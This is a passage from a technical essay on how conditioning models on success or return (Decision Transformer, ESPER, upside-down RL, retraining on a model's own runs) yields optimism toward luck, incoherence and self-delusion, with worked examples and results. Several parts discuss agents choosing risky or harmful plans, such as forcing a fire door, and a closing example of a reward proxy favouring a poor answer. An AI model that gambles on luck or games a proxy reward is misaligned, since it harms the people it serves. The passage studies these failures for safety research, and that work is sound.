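Rawat calls the optimism "an artifact of exact inference in the model, not a feature," and that seems right. Standard algorithms such as soft actor-critic, a common method for training robots in simulation, already use the repaired rule. The criticism that control as inference assumes good luck therefore applies to the exact posterior but not to most of the algorithms derived from it. As Rawat points out, the repaired versions still give some probability even to catastrophic actions, and 1.8% could be far too much if the jam were a fatal accident.

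Fine-tuning a language model on single replies mostly avoids the problem. Adding a word to a text has no random consequences, so if the reward is a fixed score for the finished text, the exact posterior and the repaired policy are the same. This changes when the model works as an agent that searches the web, runs code or deals with people, because it doesn't control the results or replies it gets.

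Any system that conditions on success in an environment with chance has the bias unless it makes one of these repairs. Both repairs require a way to separate the effects of the agent's choices from the effects of chance, such as a model of the dynamics or fresh trials of the same action. A record of successful runs doesn't provide this, and models trained to predict actions from high returns can learn the same optimism.

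## How return-conditioned models behave when chance matters

Suppose the delivery robot has no model of its building, only a log of past runs, half by the corridor and half by the old elevator. Each entry records a situation, the action the robot took and the return that followed. A return-conditioned model uses a neural network trained on such a log to predict the action from the situation and the return. To run the model, an operator requests a high return and, after each predicted action, lowers the request by the reward just received.

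Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed return-conditioned models in 2019 as upside-down reinforcement learning, which predicts actions from returns, whereas ordinary RL predicts returns from actions. The best-known variant, the Decision Transformer of 2021, uses the network design behind language models and reads the whole history of a run. The Decision Transformer learns once from a fixed log, while upside-down RL repeatedly trains on new runs collected with its latest policy. In *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) treat the Decision Transformer as essentially a single round of the older method. The network design seems to matter less than the conditioning. Rawat notes that a small, plain network matched the Decision Transformer on most of a standard set of simulated walking and running tasks.

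The attraction is that predicting actions is supervised learning, which is stable and easy to debug, whereas RL algorithms are often neither.

### Past behavior, reweighted

With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network, we can write down what the model learns. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive it from Bayes' rule:

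π(a given s, R) = β(a given s) × p(R given s, a) / p(R given s)

Here β is the behavior that produced the log and serves as the prior, and R is the requested return. The model's probability of taking an action is the action's probability under β, multiplied by the ratio of how often R followed that action to how often it followed on average. All these probabilities come from the log, so the formula also assumes that later actions will resemble the logged ones.

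In the robot's log, corridor runs return -1, and elevator runs return 0 or -10 with equal probability. If the operator asks for 0, the best return in the log, the formula gives the elevator a probability of 100%, because no corridor run ever returned 0. The robot then averages -5, which is worse than the log's average of -3. Exact inference at temperature 1, which has the same optimism bias, took the elevator only 57.6% of the time.

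If the operator asks for -1 instead, the robot always takes the corridor. But the operator has to know that -1 is the best return the robot can reliably get in the building. Asking for the log's average of -3 doesn't work, because no run returned -3. The formula is undefined there, so the network's behavior depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

### Gambling for a prize that was free

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example in which the requested return is reasonable. An agent has three actions, which appear equally often in the log. One action always returns 1. The other two are gambles with negative average returns. One of these gambles returns 1 half the time and -6 otherwise, for an average of -2.5.

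Now ask for a return of 1. The safe action produced that return every time and the gamble produced it half the time, so the safe action gets two-thirds of the probability and the gamble gets one-third. The average return is

2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (-2.5) = -0.17

although the agent could have had 1 for certain. More data doesn't help, because these are already the exact probabilities that unlimited data would give. The model has correctly answered the question of what the agent was probably doing when it received 1.

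Paster and colleagues prove a general condition for when a request works. A goal is consistently achievable if the model, run with that goal as its request, achieves it every time. For any goal that occurs in the log, this holds exactly when

p(next state given history) = p(next state given history and goal achieved)

where the history includes the action just taken. Learning that a run reached the goal must therefore reveal nothing about how chance events turned out. A return of 1 fails the test in the gambling game, because it raises the gamble's chance of winning from 50% to 100%. The condition has to hold given the full history, and the policy has to remember that history. An earlier draft of the paper conditioned only on the latest state and action, until other researchers found a counterexample.

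### Conditioning on what the agent controls

The theorem suggests fixing this by replacing each run's return with a number that luck doesn't affect. Paster and colleagues' version, ESPER, works in three phases.

First, a network sorts the logged runs into clusters. A second network uses the cluster labels to predict the agent's actions, and a third uses them to predict the next state. Training rewards the sorting network when its labels help predict the actions and penalizes it when they help predict the next state, so the labels should describe what the agent did rather than how lucky it was. In the gambling game, the natural clusters are the three actions.

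The second phase computes the average return in each cluster. The third phase trains an ordinary return-conditioned model, but labels each run with its cluster's average return instead of its own. A request for a return of 1 now matches only the safe action, because the runs in which the gamble returned 1 are labeled -2.5.

The experiments compared ESPER with ordinary return conditioning and with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), an RL method that estimates the value of each action and deliberately underestimates it for actions that are rare in the data. They used the gambling game and two other tasks. In Connect Four, the agent could win by playing well or by stacking pieces in the rightmost column, which the opponent failed to block 20% of the time. In a shortened version of the number puzzle 2048, new tiles appeared at random. The best possible average return was 1 in every task.

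| Task | Return conditioning | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | -0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

These are the best results from trying different requested returns. In 2048, increasing the data from 5% of the log to all 5 million frames did not improve return conditioning, but it brought ESPER's results closer to the requested returns.

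The Connect Four score for return conditioning is uncertain. It is 0.80 in the paper's results table, but according to the text the method never exceeded 0.2, and a version with a simpler network scored 0.24. The higher number is more plausible by a rough calculation. Half the logged games came from a near-perfect player and half from one that only stacked pieces on the right. If the first player always won and the second won 20% of the time, the second would account for one-sixth of the wins, and a model that copied the winners would average about 0.73. ESPER is ahead in either case, but whether return conditioning beat CQL depends on which number is right.

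ESPER has to learn to predict the environment, so it may fail in environments that are hard to predict. Its adversarial training is also sensitive to settings. In the gambling game, versions whose clusters leaked information about the next state performed worse, as the theorem predicts. If the environment involves no chance, every run can have its own cluster, and ESPER reduces to ordinary return conditioning.

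### How much chance is too much

Few environments are perfectly predictable, so it matters how quickly the method degrades. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a bound for runs of H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step:

requested return - actual average return ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

Here ε is the largest chance, at any step, that the reward or next state differs from the usual one, and α is the share of logged runs that earned exactly the requested return. The bound also assumes that the requested return falls by the reward received at each step. Randomness in the starting state does not weaken the bound.

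The 1/α term appears because surprises may be rare among all runs but common among the runs that match an unusual request. If one run in 1,000 contains a lucky surprise and one in 500 earns the requested return, half of the matching runs could be due to luck.

If runs last 10 steps and one step in 1,000 has an unexpected outcome, the shortfall is at most 0.4 points out of a possible 10 when half the logged runs earned the requested return. When only one run in 100 earned it, the bound is 10.2 points, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the whole possible return. Requesting a return that few logged runs earned therefore weakens the guarantee, just as an improbable condition weakens the bound p(harm) / p(success).

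In the elevator example, a better request solved the problem. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also construct a case that no request solves. Action A gives a reward of 1 with probability 99%, and action B gives a reward of 1 with probability 1%; otherwise the reward is 0. B makes up 99% of the logged actions.

| Request | Weight of A | Weight of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 × 0.99 | 0.99 × 0.01 | 50% |
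| 0 | 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.99 × 0.99 | 0.01% |

No other return occurs in the log. The best the operator can get is a coin toss between the actions, which averages 0.5, while always choosing A would average 0.99. Under the bound, the average return can fall short of the requested 1 by at most 0.525. The actual shortfall is 0.5, so the bound is nearly exact here. Conditioning still improved greatly on the logged behavior, which averaged only 0.02.

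A second round would also help. If the coin-tossing policy produced a new log and the operator again asked for 1, the model would choose A 99% of the time. In the gambling game, each further round halves the odds of gambling. But the robot would keep taking the elevator after any number of rounds if the operator kept asking for 0.

### Too few good runs to learn from

Return conditioning can fail even when the environment involves no chance. In another example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, a good first action leads to a place where the right move gives a reward of 1 per step, and a bad one leads to a place where the right move gives 0.5. The right move makes up 10% of the logged moves in the good place and 50% in the bad one.

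The probability of a return of k is then proportional to 0.1^k after the good action and 0.25^k after the bad one, because the bad place gives half a point per step, so k points there take 2k right moves. A request for 1 point makes the bad action 71% likely, and a request for 5 makes it 99% likely. Only a return above H/2 indicates the good action, because the bad place can't produce one. With H = 20, at most one run in 10 billion has such a return. In general, the log needs on the order of 10^(H/2) runs to include one.

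Dynamic programming works out the value of each state from the values of the states that follow, so it needs only enough examples of each individual move. It can also combine the good beginning of one run with the good ending of another, which researchers call stitching. Return conditioning can't do this in general because it learns from the totals of whole runs.

The same problem appeared in simulation. In one navigation task, a ring of penalties surrounded the goal, so logged runs that reached it usually had negative returns, and the return-conditioned models never learned to earn a positive return. On standard benchmarks, dynamic programming did better than return conditioning on most datasets, but return conditioning did well with a small set of good human demonstrations. Neither result involved chance, so a return-conditioned model's poor performance isn't by itself evidence of optimism.

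### Planning around a cooperative world

The Trajectory Transformer, a relative of the Decision Transformer, predicts a run's states, actions and rewards as one sequence. It then searches the predicted sequences for one with a high return. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) shows that this search also favors actions that do well only by luck. Suppose one action leads to 10 or -10 and another to 6 or 4, with equal probability in each case. The search finds a sequence ending in 10 and chooses the first action, which averages 0, over the second, which averages 5. This happens because the search selects the next state along with the action, although the agent controls only the action.

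One test of return-conditioned models used a simple driving simulation. A car follows another, which brakes hard at the last moment half the time and speeds away the other half. The following car earns reward for distance and loses 100 points if it crashes. Nothing reveals in advance whether the lead car will brake.

| Method | Runs without a crash | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer, asked for the highest return in the data | 50% | 28.5 |
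| Decision Transformer, asked for the best logged driver's average | 100% | 68.9 |
| Decision Transformer, request tuned by hand | 100% | 73.4 |
| Trajectory Transformer, default search | 100% | 58.8 |
| Trajectory Transformer, more aggressive search | 91.7% | 67.3 |
| Separate models of driver and world | 100% | 78.5 |

When asked for the highest return, the Decision Transformer crashed every time the lead car braked. The crash penalty had no effect on its choice because no run with a crash earned the requested return. In the two Trajectory Transformer rows, the aggressive search had a higher average return than the default search, so a developer who tuned the search by average return would have picked the version that crashes.

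The last row shows Villaflor and colleagues' fix. It trains one model of the driver's behavior and another of how the world might respond, tries every combination of predicted behavior and response, and picks the behavior whose worst predicted outcome is best. This makes planning pessimistic instead of optimistic, which suits driving but may be too cautious elsewhere.

In a more realistic driving simulator, the differences were smaller. In dense town traffic, the repaired method completed 96.3% of routes, compared with 92.0% for the Decision Transformer with the highest request and 89.0% for the Trajectory Transformer. Plain imitation completed 95.3%, and an RL method that learns cautious value estimates completed 99.0%. On a harder set of routes, the Decision Transformer with the highest request had 1.7 collisions per kilometer, compared with 1.9 for the repaired method and 4.6 for plain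 imitation, but its results varied widely between training runs. The bias is clear in tasks designed to isolate it, but in more complex settings other sources of error can outweigh it.

Other agents are also a source of luck. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that a high return in a competitive game may only mean that the opponent was weak. To address this, an earlier method labeled each action with its return against a worst-case opponent. Those labels are accurate only when the game itself has no randomness, a restriction the 2025 paper aims to remove.

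### What newer guarantees still assume

Schmidhuber's 2019 paper acknowledged the problem with chance and suggested using expected returns. Many developers used the simpler method anyway, partly because many environments are almost deterministic. Štrupl and colleagues prove that upside-down RL stays near the optimum over many rounds of training if the environment is close enough to deterministic and one of three further conditions holds: the set of possible starting states meets a certain requirement, only one policy is optimal in the deterministic version, or each round mixes in some random behavior. This extends the guarantee from one round to many, but still requires near-determinism. In some environments with more chance, an arbitrarily small change in the odds makes the success rate jump. The proofs also assume unlimited data and a perfect fit.

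Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, drop a different assumption, that the request must follow the return of a single logged run. At each step, their method sets the requested return to the highest that any logged run achieved from the current state. This allows the model to combine parts of different runs, known as stitching, and the operator no longer has to choose a request. If the environment is deterministic, the method provably finds the best policy that the data covers after enough rounds of relabeling.

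When outcomes depend on chance, this rule could make matters worse. The highest return in the robot's log is 0, so the method would automatically choose the elevator. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can learn an arbitrarily bad policy in such environments and call this an open problem. The method has also improved stitching only modestly in practice so far. On one medium-sized maze, where a score of 100 is roughly expert performance, it raised the Decision Transformer's score from 0 to about 3, while a hybrid that included dynamic programming reached about 50.

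*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* removes the need for near-determinism but promises less. It proves that conditioning exactly on a real yes-or-no success never lowers the success rate, however much chance is involved. For a single decision, the relative improvement is

variance of the actions' success rates / (average success rate)²

and with several steps it is at least this much in every state. The quantity can be tiny. If two equally common actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, conditioning raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain. At least this failure is visible, because the policy hardly changes, and developers can measure that change without new runs.

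On this account, counting on luck comes from choosing the wrong success event. The robot's operators want a high average return, not a "return of at least 0", and the paper shows how to turn a high average into an event. The method rescales returns to lie between 0 and 1, so that -10 becomes 0, -1 becomes 0.9 and 0 becomes 1. For each logged run, it then tosses a coin whose probability of heads is the run's rescaled return, and counts heads as success. Corridor runs now succeed 90% of the time and elevator runs 50%. After conditioning on success, the robot takes the corridor 64% of the time, and the average return rises from -3 to -2.43. Further rounds bring the robot closer to always taking the corridor.

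The drawback is slow progress when the worst case is very bad. If returns can fall to -1,000, a minute's difference between two safe routes changes the success rate by only 0.001, and conditioning barely favors the quicker one.

A return threshold can work better than these faithful labels, provided it isn't set too high. The paper's example has 100 actions, all equally common in the data. One reliably returns about 0.9, and the other 99 average 0.5 but often return close to 0 or 1. If we give those 99 the same typical spread, faithful labels raise the reliable action's probability from 1% to 1.8%, and a threshold of 0.8 raises it to about 3%. A threshold of 0.99 lowers it to about 0.2%, because the others reach 0.99 more often than the reliable action.

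The guarantee covers only the success rate. The robot that forces a fire door to deliver its parcel has improved by this measure.

### Asking for a limit on harm

Some return-conditioned models let an operator request both a reward and a limit on safety cost, such as a robot entering a forbidden area at most 20 times. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that actual costs often differed from requested ones. In some tasks the models exceeded the limit, in some they were needlessly cautious, and in others they did both, depending on the limit requested.

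Their method drops the assumption that a model delivers the cost it is asked for. It starts from a request known to be safe and measures the cost of running the model with it. A statistical model then estimates the costs of nearby requests and how uncertain those estimates are. The method tries a new request only if a pessimistic estimate of its cost is within the limit. Because it adjusts only two numbers, it needs few trials.

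This method was the only one of seven to stay within the cost limit in all nine simulated robot tasks. The same kind of model, given the standard requests, exceeded the limit in two tasks, once by more than a factor of two.

Wachi and colleagues prove that the method stays within the limit with high probability. The proof requires a safe starting request and a cost that changes smoothly with the request. Their justification for the statistical model again assumes a nearly deterministic environment. They also warn that a few unsafe runs may occur in practice. The limit applies to the average cost, so it restrains rare disasters only if the cost measure gives them values large enough to affect the average.

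### What would settle the question for large models

Developers rarely give a language model a target return when they run it, but they often sample many of its answers, keep the correct ones and train the model to imitate them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) interprets the usual methods of learning from human preferences as large-scale conditioning on preferred outcomes too.

Luck from the environment doesn't affect written answers. In tasks where it does play a role, repeated training helps prevent a bias toward luck. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* proves that a small training step toward successful runs, followed by fresh runs, moves the model in the same direction as REINFORCE, a classic RL algorithm that increases the expected success rate. A model trained this way on an accurate measure of success has no built-in bias toward luck. The bias is more likely when a model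 learns once from fixed records of acting in the world and is then asked for an exceptional result.

The amount of luck in such records can be partly measured. *Divergent Paths* (2026) took runs in which language-model agents had gathered evidence about simulated patients, and had the agents produce the final diagnosis again from the same evidence. In a substantial minority of the weaker models' runs, getting the diagnosis right was close to a coin toss. This luck comes from the model's own output, not from the patient, but it can still give earlier steps undeserved credit.

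Luck can also affect an agent's later decisions without any training, because many agents write down lessons from past runs and read them before the next one. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) tests whether a lesson written after a lucky or unlucky outcome changes which tool a fresh session of the same model would use first. In an exploratory analysis, luck affected the next decision through these lessons in two of the tested setups, even though the models there responded little to a bare instruction. This result is suggestive, but it covers only the first choice of tool, not the harm that might follow.

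A more decisive experiment would rerun the same action many times from saved situations to measure how much of each outcome was luck. Researchers could then train two copies of a large model on the same runs, one with the actual outcomes and the other with outcomes averaged over the reruns. Both copies would choose between a safe option and a gamble with known odds, including gambles with a small chance of a very large loss. If the copies chose alike, optimism would matter little in practice. If the first copy gambled more, and larger models and more data didn't close the gap, the failures in these small examples would also apply to large models. Averaging over reruns is possible in a simulator, but an interaction with a real person, such as a first email, can't be rerun from the same starting point, so this fix would be hardest to apply where agents deal with people.

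## Whether a conditioned predictor foresees its own actions

Two errors remain even when a model has learned its data perfectly and no lucky runs mislead it. Both arise because the model learned from the behavior of others and must now choose actions itself. Incoherence means valuing an action as if the agents in the data will make the later choices. Self-delusion means treating the model's own guess as if somebody well informed had made it. More data of the same kind fixes neither error, because the model already predicts that data correctly.

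### The mountain race

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of incoherence. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2026) illustrates it with a race in which a runner chooses between a ridge path and a forest path. The ridge path forks, and one branch always wins while the other ends in a chasm. The forest path also forks, but each branch wins 75% of the time. A runner who knows the way should take the ridge and win every time.

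Suppose a predictor learns from runners who choose at random at every fork, and we condition it on winning. Random runners win 50% of the time on the ridge and 75% of the time in the forest, so Bayes' rule gives

p(ridge given win) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.75) = 40%

At the ridge fork, the same conditioning picks the correct branch every time, because nobody who fell into the chasm won. The predictor therefore avoids the ridge 60% of the time because of a mistake it would never make. It wins 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 85% of its races, but would win all of them if it always took the ridge.

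The 40% figure correctly describes the data, since 40% of the random runners who won had taken the ridge. But it assumes that later choices follow the prior, and in the real race they follow the conditioned policy. If we use the policy's own success rate on the ridge, which is 100%, the probability of taking the ridge becomes 1 / (1 + 0.75) = 57%, and the win rate becomes 89%. This policy is coherent but not optimal, because it still takes the forest path 43% of the time.

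The error grows with the number of correct choices a plan needs. If the ridge had ten forks, a random runner would survive it one time in 1,024. The conditioned predictor would then take the ridge 0.13% of the time, although it would again make no mistakes there. Skilled runners in the data reduce the error. If 10% of the recorded runners always took the original ridge and turned correctly, the predictor would take that ridge 49% of the time instead of 40%.

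Karwowski and Douglas measure incoherence as the KL divergence between the agent's policy and one that favors each action according to its chance of success under the agent's own later choices. In the race, these policies are 40/60 and 57/43, which gives a divergence of 0.06 nats.

### Retraining on one's own runs

The remedy is to let the conditioned policy run many races, train the predictor on the results, and condition it on winning again. In the new data, the policy never takes a wrong turn on the ridge, so it wins every race it runs there. In the second round, the weights are 0.4 × 1 for the ridge and 0.6 × 0.75 for the forest, which raises the ridge's share to 47%.

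| Rounds | Takes the ridge | Wins | Incoherence at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 85.0% | 0.059 nats |
| 2 | 47.1% | 86.8% | 0.021 nats |
| 3 | 54.2% | 88.6% | 0.002 nats |
| 5 | 67.8% | 92.0% | 0.024 nats |
| 10 | 89.9% | 97.5% | 0.261 nats |
| 20 | 99.4% | 99.8% | 0.523 nats |

Incoherence falls and then rises because retraining keeps pushing the policy toward winning even after it reaches the coherent 57%. Karwowski and Douglas saw the same pattern in simulations. They prove that incoherence vanishes in the limit if the temperature used to measure it falls toward zero as the rounds continue.

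Douglas and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to an optimal policy when the goal is a yes-or-no event, runs have a fixed length, and the starting prior gives every action some probability in every state. If no recorded runner had taken the ridge, retraining would never produce a policy that takes it.

The prior can also keep some influence over the choice among equally good actions. If the forest path also led to a win every time, the first round would give the ridge path a one-third share. Later rounds would not change that share, since both paths would then always lead to a win.

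### Three procedures with the same result

The main theorem in Karwowski and Douglas is that, when actions have certain consequences, retraining produces the same policies as two other procedures.

One of these is lowering the temperature. As with the repeated training described earlier, k rounds of retraining have the same effect as conditioning the original prior once at temperature 1/k. In the race, we can treat a finish that wins 75% of the time as having a fixed reward of ln 0.75. Halving the temperature then weights each finish by the square of its chance of winning. The ridge has a weight of 0.5, because half of the random runners there reach the certain win, and the forest has a weight of 0.75² = 0.5625. The ridge's share is 0.5 / 1.0625 = 47%, as in the second round of retraining.

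The other procedure keeps the original prior but adds the logarithm of the latest posterior policy's probabilities to the original reward, then conditions again. In the race, this adds ln 0.4 to the reward for choosing the ridge and ln 0.6 to the reward for choosing the forest, with similar changes at the later forks. The result is again 47%. If we instead add each new logarithm to the already adjusted reward, every step doubles the effective number of rounds, so three steps are equivalent to eight rounds.

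When outcomes depend on chance, retraining is still equivalent to folding the posterior into the reward, but neither is equivalent to lowering the temperature. In one counterexample, two rounds of retraining give an action a probability of 25/61, or 41.0%, while halving the temperature gives 7/17, or 41.2%. The results differ because retraining averages an action's chance of success over the possible outcomes and then squares it, while halving the temperature squares the chance of success for each outcome before averaging, which gives more weight to lucky outcomes.

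The paper also states that retraining never lowers the expected return, but the proof covers only the probability of being optimal. The two are the same for a yes-or-no goal but can differ when rewards are numerical and chance is involved. In the earlier elevator example, one round of exact conditioning lowered the average return, and more rounds would make the robot take the elevator even more often.

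### When a guess looks like knowledge

Self-delusion can occur when the people in the data knew something that the model can't see. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that sees only the expert's choices and their results learns that the expert opens each box half the time and that the opened box always holds the prize.

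The model now has to choose, and it picks box 1 at random. This choice becomes part of the history from which it predicts what comes next. In its data, opening box 1 always meant the prize was there, so it predicts a prize with certainty, even though the true probability is 50%.

The mistake is to condition on an action when the model should intervene with it. Conditioning treats the action as something observed, which may carry information about its causes. Intervening treats it as something set from outside, which can only affect what comes later. If θ is the hidden fact, a the action and o what followed, the two updates are

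conditioning: p(θ given a, o) ∝ p(θ) × p(a given θ) × p(o given θ, a)

intervening: p(θ given do(a), o) ∝ p(θ) × p(o given θ, a)

The notation do(a) marks an action as an intervention. Conditioning on do(a) differs from conditioning on a only in leaving out the factor p(a given θ), which measures how strongly an expert's choice of a would be evidence for θ. When the model chose a without knowing θ, its choice is not evidence about θ, so the factor should be left out.

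Ortega and colleagues also simulated a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time, pulling each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose an imitator pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. The failure makes arm 3 three times less likely to be the best, compared with any other arm. But if the imitator treats its own pull as an expert's, the pull makes arm 3 six times more likely, so its odds double after a failure. Repeated failures on arm 3 then have opposite effects on the probability that it is the best arm:

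| Unpaid pulls of arm 3 | Conditioning | Intervening |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 80% | 0.3% |

In two of the three simulated runs with conditioning, the imitator mostly pulled a bad arm, in one of them 19 times out of 20. In the three runs with intervening, which amounts to Thompson sampling, it explored more and was mostly pulling the best arm by the end.

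Douglas and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism contributes to made-up facts in language models. A model that lacks information about who wrote a research paper may output "Maxwell". People who write down an author's name usually know it, so the model then treats its own output as evidence that Maxwell is the author and repeats the name.

The error disappears if the model can observe everything the expert knew, and it is small if its observations reveal most of it.

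### Teaching a model to discount its own choices

A model trained only to predict the next item in a record learns the conditioning version. Ortega and colleagues propose counterfactual teaching, a training method that leads to the intervening version. The model acts in a task, and at each step an expert who knows the hidden fact reveals the action they would have taken. Training penalizes the model for giving the expert's action a low probability, but the model's own action goes into the history. Over many tasks, the model's actions are unrelated to the hidden facts, so it learns not to infer those facts from its own actions. It learns to predict observations in the ordinary way.

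The proof assumes a network flexible enough to represent the right answer. It also requires an expert who knows the hidden fact and can respond during training to whatever the model does, which is harder to arrange. Recorded demonstrations aren't enough, however many there are. If the recorded expert pulled arm 1 and the model pulls arm 3, the recording doesn't show what would have followed. Another demonstration that begins with arm 3 may come from a machine with a different best arm. Ortega and colleagues call learning from demonstrations alone an open problem.

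Douglas and colleagues show that retraining the model on its own runs also works, and this method needs no expert. If the model opens boxes at random 1,000 times, it will find a frog about 500 times, and a model trained on those results will predict a prize half the time. But the true outcomes must come from the environment, and the failures must stay in the data. If developers kept only the successful runs, every opened box in the data would again contain a prize. Training a language model on its own text without an outside check would likewise confirm its delusions.

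### Tests on small models

Ortega and colleagues didn't train any networks, but Douglas and colleagues tested both errors on small transformers, the type of network behind language models. They tested self-delusion with a padlock that had 15 switches. The first ten digits of the code never changed and the last five were random, but the experts in the data always knew the whole code. The trained model was far too confident that its own guesses had opened the lock. Its predictions differed from the true probabilities by 1.39 nats. Training on its own attempts reduced this to 0.18 nats but barely changed how often it found the code, which rose from 16.3% to 17.1%.

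The researchers tested for incoherence by training a model with 2.7 million parameters on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, then conditioning it on winning against an opponent who moved at random. When the model moved first, two rounds of training on its own games raised its average score from 0.71 to 0.83, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. But the measure of incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05 after the first round and rose to 4.63 after the second. This doesn't contradict the theory, which guarantees a fall only in the limit. Retraining improved the model's scores, but the experiment doesn't show that it did so by removing incoherence.

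Karwowski and Douglas later computed incoherence exactly in 140 small random environments with between 4 and 122 states. Incoherence correlated moderately (0.40) with how often planning around random later moves gives the wrong action. Over four rounds of retraining, return rose as incoherence fell, and the correlation within each environment averaged 0.98. They suggest monitoring incoherence during training, but that may work only early on, since in the mountain race the win rate and incoherence both rise after the third round.

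### Mildness that training removes

A conditioned predictor that avoids long, demanding plans may look safe, since many harmful plans require a long series of correct steps. But part of this restraint may come from incoherence, because the predictor underestimates how well it will choose later. Retraining removes this part of the restraint and makes the agent more capable. It also moves the agent toward maximizing, and when actions have deterministic consequences, the effect is the same as lowering the temperature. Safety tests run before retraining could therefore be misleading about the retrained agent.

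Whether this restraint is a defect depends partly on what the designer wanted. Always taking the right branch on the ridge diverges from the random prior by ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A KL-regularized agent at temperature 1 subtracts this from the ridge's value, which becomes -0.69, while the forest's value is ln 0.75, or -0.29. Exponentiating these values gives weights of 0.5 and 0.75, so the agent chooses the ridge with the same 40% probability. This agent does account for its later choices, but it is penalized when they differ from the prior. A designer who wants that penalty can keep measuring divergence from the original prior. Retraining removes the penalty because each round's policy becomes the next round's prior.

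Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers might deliberately keep both errors to limit what powerful models can do. They imagine training data that could leave an agent mistaken about what it can control or which long plans it could carry out. But ordinary training on outcomes would tend to correct these mistakes, and developers have strong reasons to train this way because it improves performance.

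Incoherence doesn't reliably favor harmless actions either. Suppose the delivery robot can reach a desk by a safe ten-step procedure, which always works if the robot gets every step right, or by forcing a fire door, which works 75% of the time. If its prior gives it only a 1 in 1,024 chance of completing the procedure, conditioning on delivery makes it force the door 99.9% of the time. The error favors plans that tolerate mistakes, and a crude plan can do so better than a careful one. Self-delusion is also a poor safeguard because it makes an agent too sure of things it doesn't know.

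### Signs in current language models

Language models sometimes draw conclusions from their own past output. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total of numbers over many turns, and replaced the models' earlier answers with a history in which a chosen share were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more errors the models made at turn 100. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect after a correct history, got worse when the history contained errors.

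This fits self-delusion fairly well. The planted errors were not evidence of the model's ability, yet it continued as if a careless writer had produced the text. Qwen3 models trained with RL to reason before answering didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that RL makes models try to succeed at the task instead of continuing the text. They also note that these models no longer had their earlier reasoning in context, which may have reduced the influence of past turns.

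In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found something close to the slot-machine prediction. They gave Google's Gemma 2 models histories in which one arm appeared many times. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent arm 96% of the time, even when its rewards were low, while the 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time. The researchers suspect the habit comes from training on recorded text, and RL on the models' own outputs made them explore more. But simple copying would also explain the small model's behavior, and the improvement with size suggests that something other than unavoidable self-delusion was involved.

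Evidence for incoherence is weaker. An incoherent agent should underrate its chances on tasks it can complete, but language-model agents usually overrate theirs. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) report that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that every model they tested was overconfident, and that several grew more overconfident during a multi-step task. An agent could state high confidence and still choose timidly, but the models in Barkan and colleagues' study made roughly rational choices given the probabilities they stated. Self-delusion would produce overconfidence, though overconfidence has many other possible causes.

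Evidence from time estimates is mixed on whether models predict their own behavior or that of the people in their training data. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, found that models overestimated the duration of their own tasks by a factor of four to seven, often predicting minutes, as for a person, when the task took seconds. In *AgentTime* (2026), however, Claude Fable 5's estimates for a skilled human were about four times as long as its estimates for itself. So at least some recent models distinguish their own behavior from a human's, even if they don't predict their own accurately.

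A direct test for incoherence would give an agent a choice between a forgiving route and a demanding one. Researchers would start both the agent and the original model from before RL partway along each route and measure how often each succeeds. If the agent does better on the demanding route and the original model does better on the forgiving one, an agent that still prefers the forgiving route is choosing as if the original model will take over. Researchers could also ask the agent at each step for the probability that the whole run succeeds given everything so far, which is the forecasting target in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026). Karwowski and Douglas propose a similar test with models trained on a game such as chess, where researchers control the training data and can compute the right answers.

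To test for self-delusion, researchers could have a model guess something it cannot know, such as which of two boxes holds a prize, and then ask how likely the guess is to be right. Answers consistently above 50% would show the error. For comparison, the history could present the same guess as the choice of an expert who knew the answer, in which case high confidence would be correct. Running both tests before and after RL would show whether that training removes the error, as the theory predicts.

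## Whether a prior limits the damage from a wrong reward

Suppose a language model can give only three answers to a question: a good one, a mediocre one, and a poor one containing something the reward model likes. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives them these numbers:

| Answer | Prior | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
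| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Poor | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

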